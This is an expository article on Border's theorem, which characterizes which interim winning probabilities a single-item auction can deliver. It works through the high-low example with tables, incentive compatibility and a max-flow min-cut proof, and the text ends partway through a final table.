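# Border's theorem: which interim winning probabilities a single-item auction can deliver, and how mechanism design uses the answer

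## Private types and interim winning probabilities

Border's theorem concerns auctions of a single item to bidders who each know privately how much they would pay for it. Before the auction, a bidder cannot tell whether she will win, because that depends on the others, but she can work out her chance of winning given her own valuation. Every auction therefore generates a list of winning probabilities, one for each bidder and each valuation she might have. The theorem gives the exact condition under which a given list could come from an auction. Steven Matthews conjectured it, and the economist Kim Border proved it in 1991. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, trace the question back to Eric Maskin and John Riley, who needed an answer to design auctions for bidders who dislike risk.

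Border's theorem belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an institution when its participants hold private information and act in their own interest. Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1960 work opened the field, defined a mechanism as a communication system, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Participants send messages, and a rule announced beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are the bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and what everyone pays.

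### The seller, the bidders and their types

A seller has one indivisible item and faces $n$ bidders. Only bidder $i$ knows her type $t_i$, which here is the most she would pay for the item. The seller and the other bidders know the probability $f_i(t_i)$ of each type she could have. Types are independent, so learning one bidder's type gives no information about another's.

The basic model also assumes that learning the other bidders' valuations would not change a bidder's own. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives the example of a painting. The others may be unsure of one bidder's valuation because they don't know how much she enjoys looking at the painting, and this is the only kind of uncertainty the basic model covers. They may also be unsure because she has inside knowledge of whether it is an old master or a copy. In that case, learning that her valuation was low would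 lead them to lower their own.

An ex post allocation rule specifies, for every combination of types $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, the probability $x_i(t)$ that bidder $i$ gets the item. These probabilities cannot be negative, and since there is only one item they must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(t) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The probabilities may sum to less than one because the seller can keep the item. They can be fractions because the rule may use a coin toss, for instance to break a tie.

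A bidder deciding what to do does not know $t$. Auction theorists distinguish the ex ante stage, before anyone has learned her type, the interim stage, when each bidder knows her own type and no one else's, and the ex post stage, when all the types are out. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, notes that bidders typically choose their bids at the interim stage. What a bidder can calculate at that point is the average of $x_i$ over everybody else's types. Write $t_{-i}$ for the types of all bidders except $i$, and $f_{-i}(t_{-i})$ for the probability of that combination, which by independence is just the product of the separate probabilities. Then

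$$y_i(t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} f_{-i}(t_{-i})\, x_i(t_i, t_{-i}).$$

The numbers $y_i(t_i)$, for all bidders and types, make up the interim allocation rule, which economists often call a reduced form. If types are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

The smallest interesting case has two bidders, each independently high or low with probability 1/2. Suppose the item is worth 3 to a high bidder and 2 to a low one. Each of the four combinations of types has probability 1/4. An efficient auction awards the item to the bidder who values it more, with a coin toss to break ties, while a fair lottery always awards it by coin toss.

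| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1's chance, efficient auction | Bidder 1's chance, fair lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high | low | 1 | 1/2 |
| low | high | 0 | 1/2 |
| low | low | 1/2 | 1/2 |

We get the interim rule of the efficient auction by averaging the rows in which bidder 1 has the same type. A high bidder meets a high rival half the time and then wins half the time; otherwise she meets a low rival and always wins. Her chance of winning is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. A low bidder wins only if her rival is also low and she wins the coin toss, so her chance is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Bidder 2 has the same probabilities. The interim rule of the lottery is 1/2 for both types.

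### Equilibrium and truthful reporting

So far we have assumed that the auctioneer knows the types. In practice she has to learn them from the bidders, who may have reasons to hide them. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder would gain nothing from winning if she bid her full valuation, so she will bid less. How much less depends on what she expects the others to do.

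The standard prediction of the outcome is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a plan that assigns a bid to each type a bidder might have. A set of strategies, one per bidder, is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if every bidder, whatever her type, maximizes her expected gain by following her plan, given the distribution of the others' types and given that the others follow their plans. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, works out the case of two bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If her rival bids half his valuation, a bidder with valuation $v$ who bids $b$ wins whenever his valuation is below $2b$. This happens with probability $2b$, so her expected gain is $(v-b)\cdot 2b$, which is largest at $b = v/2$. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their valuations.

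In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder needs no such calculation. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Bidding above her valuation can only add wins at prices above her valuation, and bidding below it can only lose her wins at prices below her valuation. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for her whatever the others do.

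There are many possible auction formats, some with many rounds, but the revelation principle lets us search for the best one among direct mechanisms, in which each bidder simply reports a type. Any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of any auction can be turned into a direct mechanism that collects the reported types, enters the bids those types would have made in the equilibrium into the original auction, and carries out the result. If a bidder could gain by misreporting her type, she could also have gained in the original auction by bidding as if she had that other type, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome as before. In the direct version of the first-price auction above, both bidders report their valuations, and the one with the higher report gets the item and pays half of what she reported.

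Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several researchers independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and Myerson gave it its most general form. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and the principle doesn't guarantee which one people will play. But direct mechanisms with truthful reporting are enough to determine what an auction can achieve in some equilibrium.

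A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best for each bidder on average over the others' types, given that the others report truthfully. It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best for each bidder whatever the others report. The second property implies the first, but the high-low example shows that the reverse can fail. Suppose the efficient auction charges only the winner, who pays 2 if she reported low and 8/3 if she reported high. A high bidder who tells the truth wins with probability 3/4 and gains 1/3 when she wins, for an average of 1/4. If she reports low, she wins with probability 1/4 and gains 1 when she wins, which also averages 1/4, so lying does not help her. A low bidder who reported high would pay more than the item is worth to her if she won, so the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible. But if a high bidder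 knew that her rival had reported low, telling the truth would gain her 1/3 for certain, while reporting low would give her an even chance of gaining 1. Reporting low is better on average in that case, so the auction is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

Bidders can also choose not to take part, so the usual participation constraint requires each bidder's expected gain from taking part, given her own type, to be at least zero. Roughgarden observes that without this constraint, an auction could charge everyone an infinite amount.

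### How winning probabilities fix payments

Let $q_i(t_i)$ be the average payment of bidder $i$ when she reports $t_i$, again taken over the others' types. Bidders in the basic model are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. If bidder $i$ has type $t_i$ and reports $s_i$, that gain is $t_i\, y_i(s_i) - q_i(s_i)$. Bayesian incentive compatibility then becomes

$$t_i\, y_i(t_i) - q_i(t_i) \;\ge\; t_i\, y_i(s_i) - q_i(s_i) \quad \text{for all } t_i, s_i,$$

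and the participation constraint becomes $t_i\, y_i(t_i) - q_i(t_i) \ge 0$. The ex post rule has dropped out of both. A bidder's incentives depend on her interim winning probabilities and her expected payments, and on nothing else about the auction.

This step relies on types being independent. If they were correlated, a bidder could infer something about her rivals' types from her own. A bidder of type $t_i$ who pretended to be $s_i$ would still face rivals whose types follow the distribution conditional on $t_i$, so her chance of winning would generally differ from $y_i(s_i)$, as Hartline explains. The interim rule would no longer be enough to check whether a bidder gains by lying.

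The incentive inequalities also tie payments to winning probabilities. Take two types of the same bidder, $s < t$, and drop the subscript. Type $t$ must not want to pass for $s$, and type $s$ must not want to pass for $t$. Solving both inequalities for the difference in payments gives

$$s\,\bigl(y(t) - y(s)\bigr) \;\le\; q(t) - q(s) \;\le\; t\,\bigl(y(t) - y(s)\bigr).$$

The left end cannot exceed the right end unless $y(t) \ge y(s)$ fails, so a higher type must win at least as often as a lower one. The extra amount that the higher type pays must lie between the lower and the higher valuation of her extra chance of winning. When types fill an interval that starts at zero, one can take $s$ and $t$ as close together as one likes, the two bounds close up, and adding the small steps yields the envelope formula:

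$$q(t) = t\,y(t) - \int_0^t y(z)\,dz + q(0).$$

Conversely, any interim rule that never falls as type rises is Bayesian incentive compatible when payments follow this formula. The integral is the part of the bidder's gain that the seller must leave her to get her to reveal her type.

We can check the formula on the first-price auction with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher valuation wins, so $y(v) = v$, and with $q(0) = 0$ the formula gives $q(v) = v^2 - v^2/2 = v^2/2$. This matches the auction, where a bidder wins with probability $v$ and then pays $v/2$. The second-price auction has the same interim rule. Its winner pays her rival's valuation, which averages $v/2$ when it lies below $v$, so the expected payment is again $v^2/2$. Myerson drew the general conclusion, known as the revenue equivalence theorem, that the allocation rule and the expected gain of each bidder's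 lowest type together determine the seller's expected revenue.

With only finitely many types, the bounds allow a range of expected payments. In the efficient high-low auction, a high bidder has an extra 1/2 chance of winning, so on average she must pay between 1 and 3/2 more than a low bidder, who can pay at most $2 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. A second-price auction charges a high bidder 7/4 on average and a low bidder 1/2, raising 9/4 in total. The prices of 8/3 and 2 used earlier increase the high bidder's expected payment to 2, the most the bounds permit, and raise 5/2 with the same interim allocation rule. In *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a similar range in an example with three types and chose the admissible payments that maximize revenue. In the fair lottery, high and low bidders win equally often, so both must pay the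 same amount on average, at most 1.

Payments raise no further difficulty. As Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025) observe in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, the seller can charge each bidder $q_i(t_i)$ whenever that bidder reports $t_i$, regardless of the other reports, without changing anyone's incentives. The seller can't allocate the item this way, because independently giving each bidder a 3/4 chance of winning would sometimes promise it to two bidders at once.

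### Fifty numbers against ten million combinations

Interim rules are easier to work with than ex post rules because they are much smaller. With ten bidders and five types each, an interim allocation rule has 50 numbers, while an ex post rule must give ten winning probabilities for each of the $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible combinations of types. An eleventh bidder would add five numbers to the interim rule and multiply the number of combinations by five. Gopalan and colleagues stress that the number of combinations grows exponentially even when each participant has only two types, so although most problems in mechanism design are easy to write as linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, the programs are far too large to solve directly.

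Almost everything in such a program can be written in interim terms. The incentive and participation constraints depend only on $y_i$ and $q_i$, and expected revenue is the sum of $f_i(t_i)\,q_i(t_i)$ over bidders and types. Current research uses the same simplification in less standard settings. *Reduced Forms* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2026) expresses revenue as a possibly nonlinear function of the interim winning probabilities, which allows for risk-averse bidders and bidders who invest beforehand to raise their own valuations.

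The constraint that there is only one item is the only one that is hard to express in terms of interim probabilities. It applies to each combination of types separately, while the interim rule averages over those combinations. In the high-low example, a seller might want high bidders to win with probability 1 and low bidders with probability 0. Each bidder would then win half the time on average, so the expected number of items awarded is one. The winning probabilities also rise with type, so suitable payments exist. But a quarter of the time both bidders are high, and both would have to receive the same item. Probabilities of 3/4 for high bidders and 1/4 for low bidders are feasible, because the efficient auction produces them. It is harder to tell whether 4/5 and 1/10 are feasible, or a list of 50 numbers for ten unequal bidders. The general question is which interim allocation rules can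 be produced by an ex post allocation rule.

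## What Border's theorem states

A bidder-type is a bidder paired with one of her possible types. The high-low example has four: bidder 1 high, bidder 1 low, bidder 2 high and bidder 2 low. For any set of bidder-types, the winner can come from the set only if someone in the set is present, so the probability that the winner comes from the set is at most the probability that someone in the set is present. This limit is called Border's condition, and it holds in every auction. Border's theorem states the converse, that if an interim allocation rule satisfies the condition for every set of bidder-types, then some ex post allocation rule produces that interim rule.

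### The condition for different bidders

Suppose that each bidder has finitely many types. The bidders may differ in what their types are and in how likely each type is. For each bidder $i$, choose a set $S_i$ of her types, which may be empty, and let $\Pr[S_i]$ be the chance that her type is in it, that is, the sum of $f_i(t_i)$ over the types in $S_i$. In the version that Gopalan and colleagues give, an interim allocation rule $y$ is feasible if and only if

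$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t_i \in S_i} f_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \Pr[S_i]\bigr) \quad \text{for every choice of } S_1, \dots, S_n.$$

Each term on the left is the probability that bidder $i$ has type $t_i$ and wins. Two bidders never win together, so the terms add up to the probability that some bidder $i$ wins with a type in $S_i$. On the right, $1 - \Pr[S_i]$ is the probability that bidder $i$'s type is outside $S_i$. Types are independent, so the product is the probability that every bidder's type is outside that bidder's set, and one minus the product is the probability that at least one bidder's type is inside.

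If the set contains a single bidder-type, the inequality reduces to $y_i(t_i) \le 1$. If it contains all the bidder-types, the right side is 1, and the inequality requires the expected number of items awarded to be at most one. The sets in between give the remaining constraints. Ten bidders with five types each have 50 bidder-types, and so more than $10^{15}$ sets. Most of the inequalities are redundant, and Andreyanov and colleagues have reduced the test to a check along a single curve.

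The sets $S_i$ have to be allowed to differ between bidders, because an infeasible rule can pass every test that uses the same set for each bidder. Suppose two bidders are each high, medium or low with probability 1/3. Bidder 1 is supposed to win with probability 0.9 if she is high or medium, bidder 2 with probability 0.6 if she is high, and neither is supposed to win otherwise. This rule passes every test with $S_1 = S_2$. For instance, the winner is high with probability 0.5, which is below the probability of 5/9 that someone is high. The rule fails when $S_1$ contains high and medium and $S_2$ contains only high. Bidders with these types are supposed to win with total probability $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8$, but the probability that at least one of them is present is only $1 - \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac79$, or about 0.78.

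Gopalan and colleagues connect the question to George Boole's 19th-century work on which lists of probabilities can belong to a single probability space, which he called "conditions of possible experience". They also point out that with finitely many types, the feasible set is a polytope, so some finite list of linear inequalities must describe it. Border's theorem is informative because its inequalities have a plain meaning and both sides of each are easy to compute.

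### Why every auction satisfies the condition

Proving that the condition is necessary takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be an ex post allocation rule that produces $y$, and let $f(t)$ be the probability of the combination of types $t$. Replacing each $y_i(t_i)$ by its definition as an average gives

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{t_i \in S_i} f_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) \;=\; \sum_{t} f(t) \sum_{i \,:\, t_i \in S_i} x_i(t).$$

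The inner sum on the right is the chance that the item goes to someone in the set when the types are $t$. It is zero if nobody in the set is present, because it then has no terms, and at most 1 otherwise, because there is only one item. The whole expression is therefore at most the probability that somebody in the set is present, which is the right side of Border's condition.

The argument requires no assumptions about incentives, payments or the order of types. It uses independence only to express the probability that at least one bidder has a type in the set using a product. The bound also holds for dependent types if that probability is computed from their joint distribution.

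The gap between the two sides is the probability that someone in the set is present but the item goes to a bidder outside the set or stays with the seller. When the two sides are equal, a member of the set must win whenever one is present.

### An infeasible rule and a feasible one

Border's theorem settles the high-low case left open above, in which a high bidder should win with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.1. Each bidder would then win with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.1 = 0.45$ overall, so the seller would award the item only 90% of the time.

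The table compares this rule with a slightly different one, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. There are 15 non-empty sets of bidder-types, but nine rows cover them all because swapping the two bidders changes nothing.

| Set of bidder-types | Chance someone in it is present | Chance the winner is in it, rule (0.8, 0.1) | Chance the winner is in it, rule (0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 high | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
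| 1 low | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 high, 2 high | 0.75 | **0.8** | 0.7 |
| 1 high, 2 low | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 low, 2 low | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 high, 1 low | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 high, 1 low, 2 high | 1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 1 high, 1 low, 2 low | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| all four | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rule (0.8, 0.1) fails in one row. It requires a high bidder to win 80% of the time, but both bidders are low a quarter of the time, so a high bidder can win at most 75% of the time. The seller keeps the item in 10% of cases, but this doesn't help, because high bidders can't win when both bidders are low.

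One failed row is enough to rule out an interim allocation rule, and anyone can check the failure with simple arithmetic. To confirm that a rule is feasible, we can either check every row or construct an ex post rule that generates it. The rule (0.7, 0.2) passes every row, and an ex post rule that generates it is also easy to construct. Suppose that when two high bidders meet, each gets the item with probability 1/2. A high bidder meets a high rival half the time, which contributes 0.25 to her chance of winning. The other 0.45 must come from meetings with low rivals, so she has to win 90% of those. Suppose the low rival wins the remaining 10%. This contributes 0.05 to a low bidder's chance of winning, and the other 0.15 must come from meetings between two low bidders, so each of them gets the item with probability 0.3 and the seller keeps it 40% of the time. Two low bidders meet in a quarter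 of auctions, so the item stays unsold in 10% of all auctions, as the rule implies.

### What feasibility leaves open

Border's theorem guarantees that a suitable ex post rule exists, but there may be more than one. We could also have produced (0.7, 0.2) by giving each bidder a 0.4 chance when both are high or both are low, and always letting a high bidder beat a low one. A high bidder then wins with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.7$ and a low one with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 = 0.2$. Under this rule, unlike the earlier one, the seller sometimes keeps the item when both bidders are high. Any mixture of the two rules also produces (0.7, 0.2).

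When enough of the inequalities hold with equality, only one ex post rule can produce the interim probabilities. The efficient auction gives high bidders a 3/4 chance of winning and low bidders a 1/4 chance, so the probability that a high bidder wins equals the probability that one is present, and the item is always sold. A high bidder must therefore always beat a low one. When both bidders have the same type, one of them must win, and each must win half the time to match the interim probabilities.

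Feasibility is also separate from incentive compatibility. Swapping the two probabilities in the feasible rule gives one in which high bidders win with probability 0.2 and low bidders with probability 0.7. This rule is still feasible, because the two types are equally likely and the condition does not depend on bidders' values. But no payments make truthful reporting an equilibrium, since that requires a higher type to win at least as often as a lower one. Suitable payments do exist for the rule (0.8, 0.1), where a low bidder could pay 0.2 on average and a high bidder 2.3, but that rule is infeasible because no way of awarding the item produces those probabilities.

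The theorem also does not rank feasible rules by revenue. Never awarding the item is feasible but raises no revenue. Under the rule (0.7, 0.2), the highest payments that the incentive and participation constraints permit average 0.4 for a low bidder and 1.9 for a high bidder. Expected revenue from two bidders is then 2.3, whereas the efficient auction can raise 2.5.

### Identical bidders

The condition becomes simpler when all $n$ bidders draw their types from the same distribution $f$ and the interim rule $y$ is the same for everyone. It is then enough to consider a single set $A$ of types, used for every bidder:

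$$n \sum_{t \in A} f(t)\, y(t) \;\le\; 1 - \bigl(1 - \Pr[A]\bigr)^n \quad \text{for every } A.$$

The left side is again the chance that the winner's type is in $A$, and the right side is the chance that at least one bidder's type is in $A$. For two bidders who are high or low with equal probability, there are only three inequalities: $y(\text{high}) \le \tfrac34$, $y(\text{low}) \le \tfrac34$ and $y(\text{high}) + y(\text{low}) \le 1$.

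In this setting one can also restrict attention to symmetric auctions, in which a bidder's chance of winning depends on the types present but not on her identity. Maskin and Riley (1984) explain why in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*. Given an asymmetric auction for two buyers, the seller can create a second one by reversing the buyers' roles, then toss a coin to decide which of the two to run. The combination treats both buyers alike, and if the original auction gave them the same interim probabilities, those probabilities don't change.

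Sets that differ between bidders, such as "bidder 1 high or bidder 2 low", need no separate check. If $y$ passes the test for every common set $A$, then by the theorem some auction produces $y$, and every auction satisfies the condition for all sets, including these.

### From Maskin and Riley to continuous types

Maskin and Riley needed a test of feasibility because their buyers were risk-averse. With risk-neutral bidders, a seller can often find the best auction by choosing the best winner for each combination of types separately. This doesn't work with risk-averse buyers, because a risk-averse buyer cares how her payment if she wins compares with her payment if she loses. Maskin and Riley therefore let the seller choose three functions of a buyer's type: her probability of winning, her payment if she wins and her payment if she loses. They then had to ensure that an actual auction could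 produce the first function, and requiring its values to lie between 0 and 1 was not enough to guarantee this.

Their types are single numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a common distribution. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a buyer's type is at most $s$. The test they found is

$$\int_v^1 y(s)\, dF(s) \;\le\; \int_v^1 F(s)^{n-1}\, dF(s) \quad \text{for every } v \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

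Here $F(s)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other buyers have types below $s$. The right side equals $(1 - F(v)^n)/n$. Multiplying the inequality by $n$ gives Border's condition for identical bidders, with $A$ the set of all types from $v$ upwards. A first-price auction with two buyers whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 satisfies the original inequality with equality at every $v$, since $y(s) = s$ and both sides equal $(1 - v^2)/2$. When the constraint binds over a range of types in the seller's optimization problem, $y(s) = F(s)^{n-1}$ in that range, so a buyer with such a type wins exactly as often as she has the highest type.

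Maskin and Riley proved that the inequality is necessary for every interim rule and sufficient for every piecewise differentiable rule that never falls as type rises. In an earlier version of their paper, they had proved sufficiency only for rules that rise in steps, and they credit Steven Matthews with the limiting argument that removed this restriction.

They still needed the winning probability to rise with type, which it does not always do. Maskin and Riley note that when buyers are risk-averse and the density of types declines too quickly, the best winning probability may fall in places. Types may also have no natural order, for instance if a type combines a valuation with a degree of risk aversion. In these cases, checking only the sets of highest types can miss a violation. Suppose that in the high-low example high bidders are to win with probability 0.1 and low bidders with probability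 0.8. The set of high types and the set of all types both pass, but a low bidder would have to win more than 75% of the time, and one is present only 75% of the time.

Matthews (1984), in *On the Implementability of Reduced Form Auctions*, took up the general problem. As Mishra describes it in *Border's theorem on reduced-form auction design*, Matthews asked when there is an allocation rule that generates the given interim probabilities. Matthews conjectured that it is enough to check the inequality for every measurable set of types, meaning every set to which the distribution assigns a probability. He did not assume that higher types win more often. Chen (1986) followed with a short note, *An Extension to the Implementability of Reduced Form Auctions*.

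Border gave the proof in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions* (1991). He kept the assumption that bidders are identical and their types independent, but he allowed finitely or infinitely many types and did not require them to be numbers. According to Wang's *Implementation of Reduced Form Auction for Asymmetric Bidders with Continuous Asymmetric Types*, Border later named the condition MRM, after Maskin, Riley and Matthews.

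Border dropped the assumption of identical bidders in a 2003 working paper, later published as *Reduced form auctions revisited* (Border, 2007). To do so, he restricted the analysis to finitely many types. This restriction let him use a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, which also gave simpler proofs for identical bidders. The inequality with a separate set $S_i$ for each bidder comes from this paper.

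Mierendorff (2011), in *Asymmetric reduced form auctions*, returned to asymmetric bidders, and Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013) extended the characterization to auctions of several units. Wang extended Border's 2007 statement to continuous types that may differ between bidders. As in Border's original theorem, the condition is easily shown to be necessary, and nearly all of Wang's work goes into proving that it is sufficient.

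## Why the condition is sufficient

To show directly that an interim allocation rule is feasible, a seller has to find an ex post rule that produces it. Roughgarden (2014), in *Interim Rules and Border's Theorem*, compares the search to a Sudoku puzzle. The seller fills in a table with a row for each combination of types and a column for each bidder. No row may sum to more than one, and the interim rule fixes certain averages down the columns.

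With many bidders the table is enormous, and a seller's failure to complete it doesn't prove that it can't be completed. By Border's theorem, it can be completed whenever the inequalities hold. This is hard to prove because the inequalities concern sets of bidder-types, while an award rule has to work for every combination of types.

### Matching claims to auctions

In *Generalized Reduced-Form Auctions*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013) compare the problem to Hall's marriage problem. Each man in a group is compatible with some of the women, and the question is whether every man can marry a compatible woman without two men marrying the same one. By Hall's theorem, this is possible exactly when any k of the men have at least k compatible women between them, for every k.

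In the high-low example, imagine 20 auctions in which each of the four combinations of types occurs five times. Each bidder is high in ten auctions and low in ten. Under the rule (0.8, 0.1), each bidder claims eight wins as a high type and one as a low type, which makes 18 claims. A bidder's claim as a high type fits only an auction in which she is high. There are 16 such claims, but only 15 auctions have a high bidder, so at least one claim must fail. Under the rule (0.7, 0.2), each bidder claims seven wins as a high type and two as a low type. The total is still 18, but only 14 are high-type claims, and every other set of claims also has at least as many auctions that fit it. Hall's theorem then guarantees that the claims can all be matched to different auctions. Here Hall's condition is Border's condition multiplied by 20.

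For two bidders, the theorem follows from older mathematics, as Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2011) noted in a draft of the same paper. If the seller always awards the item, bidder 2's chance of winning is one minus bidder 1's. An ex post rule is then a single grid of bidder 1's winning probabilities, with bidder 1's types as rows and bidder 2's as columns, and the interim rule fixes the average of every row and column. Lorentz (1949), Kellerer (1961) and Strassen (1965) studied when objects with given margins, such as these averages, exist. Their methods do not work for three or more bidders. Hall's theorem does not cover the general case either, because it matches whole claims to whole auctions, while winning probabilities can be any fraction. Che and colleagues therefore replaced the matching with a flow.

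### Building the network

A flow network consists of nodes joined by one-way edges, which may have limited capacity. To test an interim rule $y$, we place two layers of nodes between a source and a sink. The first layer has a node for every combination of types $t$, and the edge to it from the source has capacity $f(t)$, the probability of that combination. The second layer has a node for every bidder-type $(i, t_i)$, and its edge to the sink has capacity $f_i(t_i)\,y_i(t_i)$. We call this capacity the bidder-type's demand; it is the probability that bidder $i$ has type $t_i$ and wins. Between the layers, an edge runs from each combination to each of the $n$ bidder-types in it. These edges need no capacity limit, since at most $f(t)$ can enter the combination.

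A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, so that the amount entering each node between source and sink equals the amount leaving it. Here, probability flows from the source to each combination, up to that combination's own probability, and then to the bidder-types that win. Let $D$ be the sum of all the demands, which is the probability that the item is sold. The interim rule is feasible if and only if some flow meets every demand, so that a total of $D$ reaches the sink.

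Suppose first that an ex post rule $x$ produces $y$. Send $f(t)\,x_i(t)$ from combination $t$ to bidder $i$'s type in it. The amounts leaving $t$ add up to at most $f(t)$, because the winning probabilities add up to at most one. The amount arriving at $(i, t_i)$ is

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} f(t_i, t_{-i})\, x_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \;=\; f_i(t_i) \sum_{t_{-i}} f_{-i}(t_{-i})\, x_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \;=\; f_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i),$$

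which is exactly the demand there.

Conversely, suppose a flow meets every demand. Let $x_i(t)$ be the flow from $t$ to bidder $i$'s type, divided by $f(t)$. These numbers are non-negative and, for each combination $t$, sum to at most one over the bidders, so they form an ex post rule. The same calculation in reverse shows that its interim rule is $y$.

Roughgarden adds a "no sale" node for the remaining probability, so his version requires a flow of exactly 1. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) proves a special case with a similar network, whose first layer has a node for each set of agents who might be present.

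### From cuts to Border's inequalities

We still need to know when a flow of size $D$ exists. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, one containing the source and the other the sink. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges from the source's side to the sink's side. Everything that reaches the sink has to cross the cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. The largest flow equals the smallest cut capacity by the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson stated in a RAND report in November 1954. The lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005) reproduce a 1955 diagram of the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, with a maximum flow of 163,000 tons and a cut of the same capacity marked "The bottleneck".

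The course notes *ORIE 6330* (2020) give the usual proof. A flow is not the largest possible if more can be sent along some path from source to sink. Such a path may follow edges that have spare capacity, or go backwards along edges that already carry flow, which means reducing the flow there and sending it elsewhere. If no such path exists, the nodes that partial paths can still reach from the source form a group that excludes the sink. Every edge leaving this group must be full and every edge entering it must be empty, because otherwise the group would be larger. The flow therefore equals the capacity of the cut around the group.

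In the auction network, only some cuts matter. Take any cut, and let $S$ be the set of bidder-types on the sink's side. If a combination on the source's side contained a member of $S$, an edge of unlimited capacity would cross the cut, and no such cut can be the smallest. Every combination with a member of $S$ present must therefore be on the sink's side, where it adds its probability $f(t)$ to the capacity of the cut. A combination with no member of $S$ adds nothing if we put it on the source's side. The bidder-types outside $S$ are also on the source's side, and they add their demands. The cheapest cut for a given $S$ thus has capacity

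$$\Pr[\text{someone in } S \text{ is present}] \;+\; D \;-\; \sum_{(i,t_i) \in S} f_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i).$$

The cut's capacity is at least $D$ exactly when the last sum is no greater than the probability that someone in $S$ is present, which is Border's condition for $S$. If the condition holds for every set, every cut has capacity at least $D$, so the largest flow is $D$ and meets every demand. Dividing this flow by $f(t)$ gives an ex post rule, which completes the proof.

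The formula also measures how badly an infeasible rule fails, because the maximum flow falls short of $D$ by the largest violation of Border's condition by any set. The argument does not require independent types and works for any joint distribution $f(t)$, provided that $y_i(t_i)$ is the probability of winning conditional on $t_i$.

### The high-low example as a flow

Each of the four combinations supplies 0.25. Under the rule (0.8, 0.1), each high bidder-type has a demand of $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ and each low one has a demand of 0.05, for a total of 0.9. The three combinations with a high bidder can deliver at most 0.75 to the high types, whose total demand is 0.8. The combination of two low bidders connects only to the low types, whose total demand is 0.1. The largest flow is therefore 0.85. One way to achieve it is to let high bidders always beat low ones, split the meetings of two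 high bidders evenly, and give each low bidder 0.05 from the meetings of two low bidders.

At that point, only the combination of two low bidders has anything left to send. From there the search reaches the two low bidder-types and stops, because their demands are full and they take nothing from any other combination. The cut around these nodes has capacity $0.75 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85$. The two high bidder-types on the other side of the cut are the set that violated Border's condition by 0.05 in the earlier table.

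Under the rule (0.7, 0.2), each high type demands 0.35 and each low type demands 0.1, which again totals 0.9. Suppose we start with a poor choice and give bidder 1 all 0.25 from the combination in which both bidders are high. When only bidder 1 is high, we give each bidder 0.1, which leaves 0.05. When only bidder 2 is high, she gets all 0.25. When both are low, bidder 1 gets 0.1, which leaves 0.15. All demands are now met except that of bidder 2's high type, which has 0.25 instead of 0.35, and neither combination containing this type has any probability left to assign.

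We can solve the problem by rerouting supply. We give bidder 1's high type the 0.05 left over when only bidder 1 is high, which lets us shift 0.05 of the high-high supply from bidder 1 to bidder 2. To cover the other 0.05, we send 0.05 of the surplus from meetings of two low bidders to bidder 2's low type, which then needs 0.05 less from the meetings in which only bidder 1 is high. We give the freed 0.05 to bidder 1's high type and shift another 0.05 of the high-high supply to bidder 2. Dividing the resulting flows by 0.25 gives the award rule.

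| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Flow to bidder 1 | Flow to bidder 2 | Bidder 1's chance | Bidder 2's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| high | low | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
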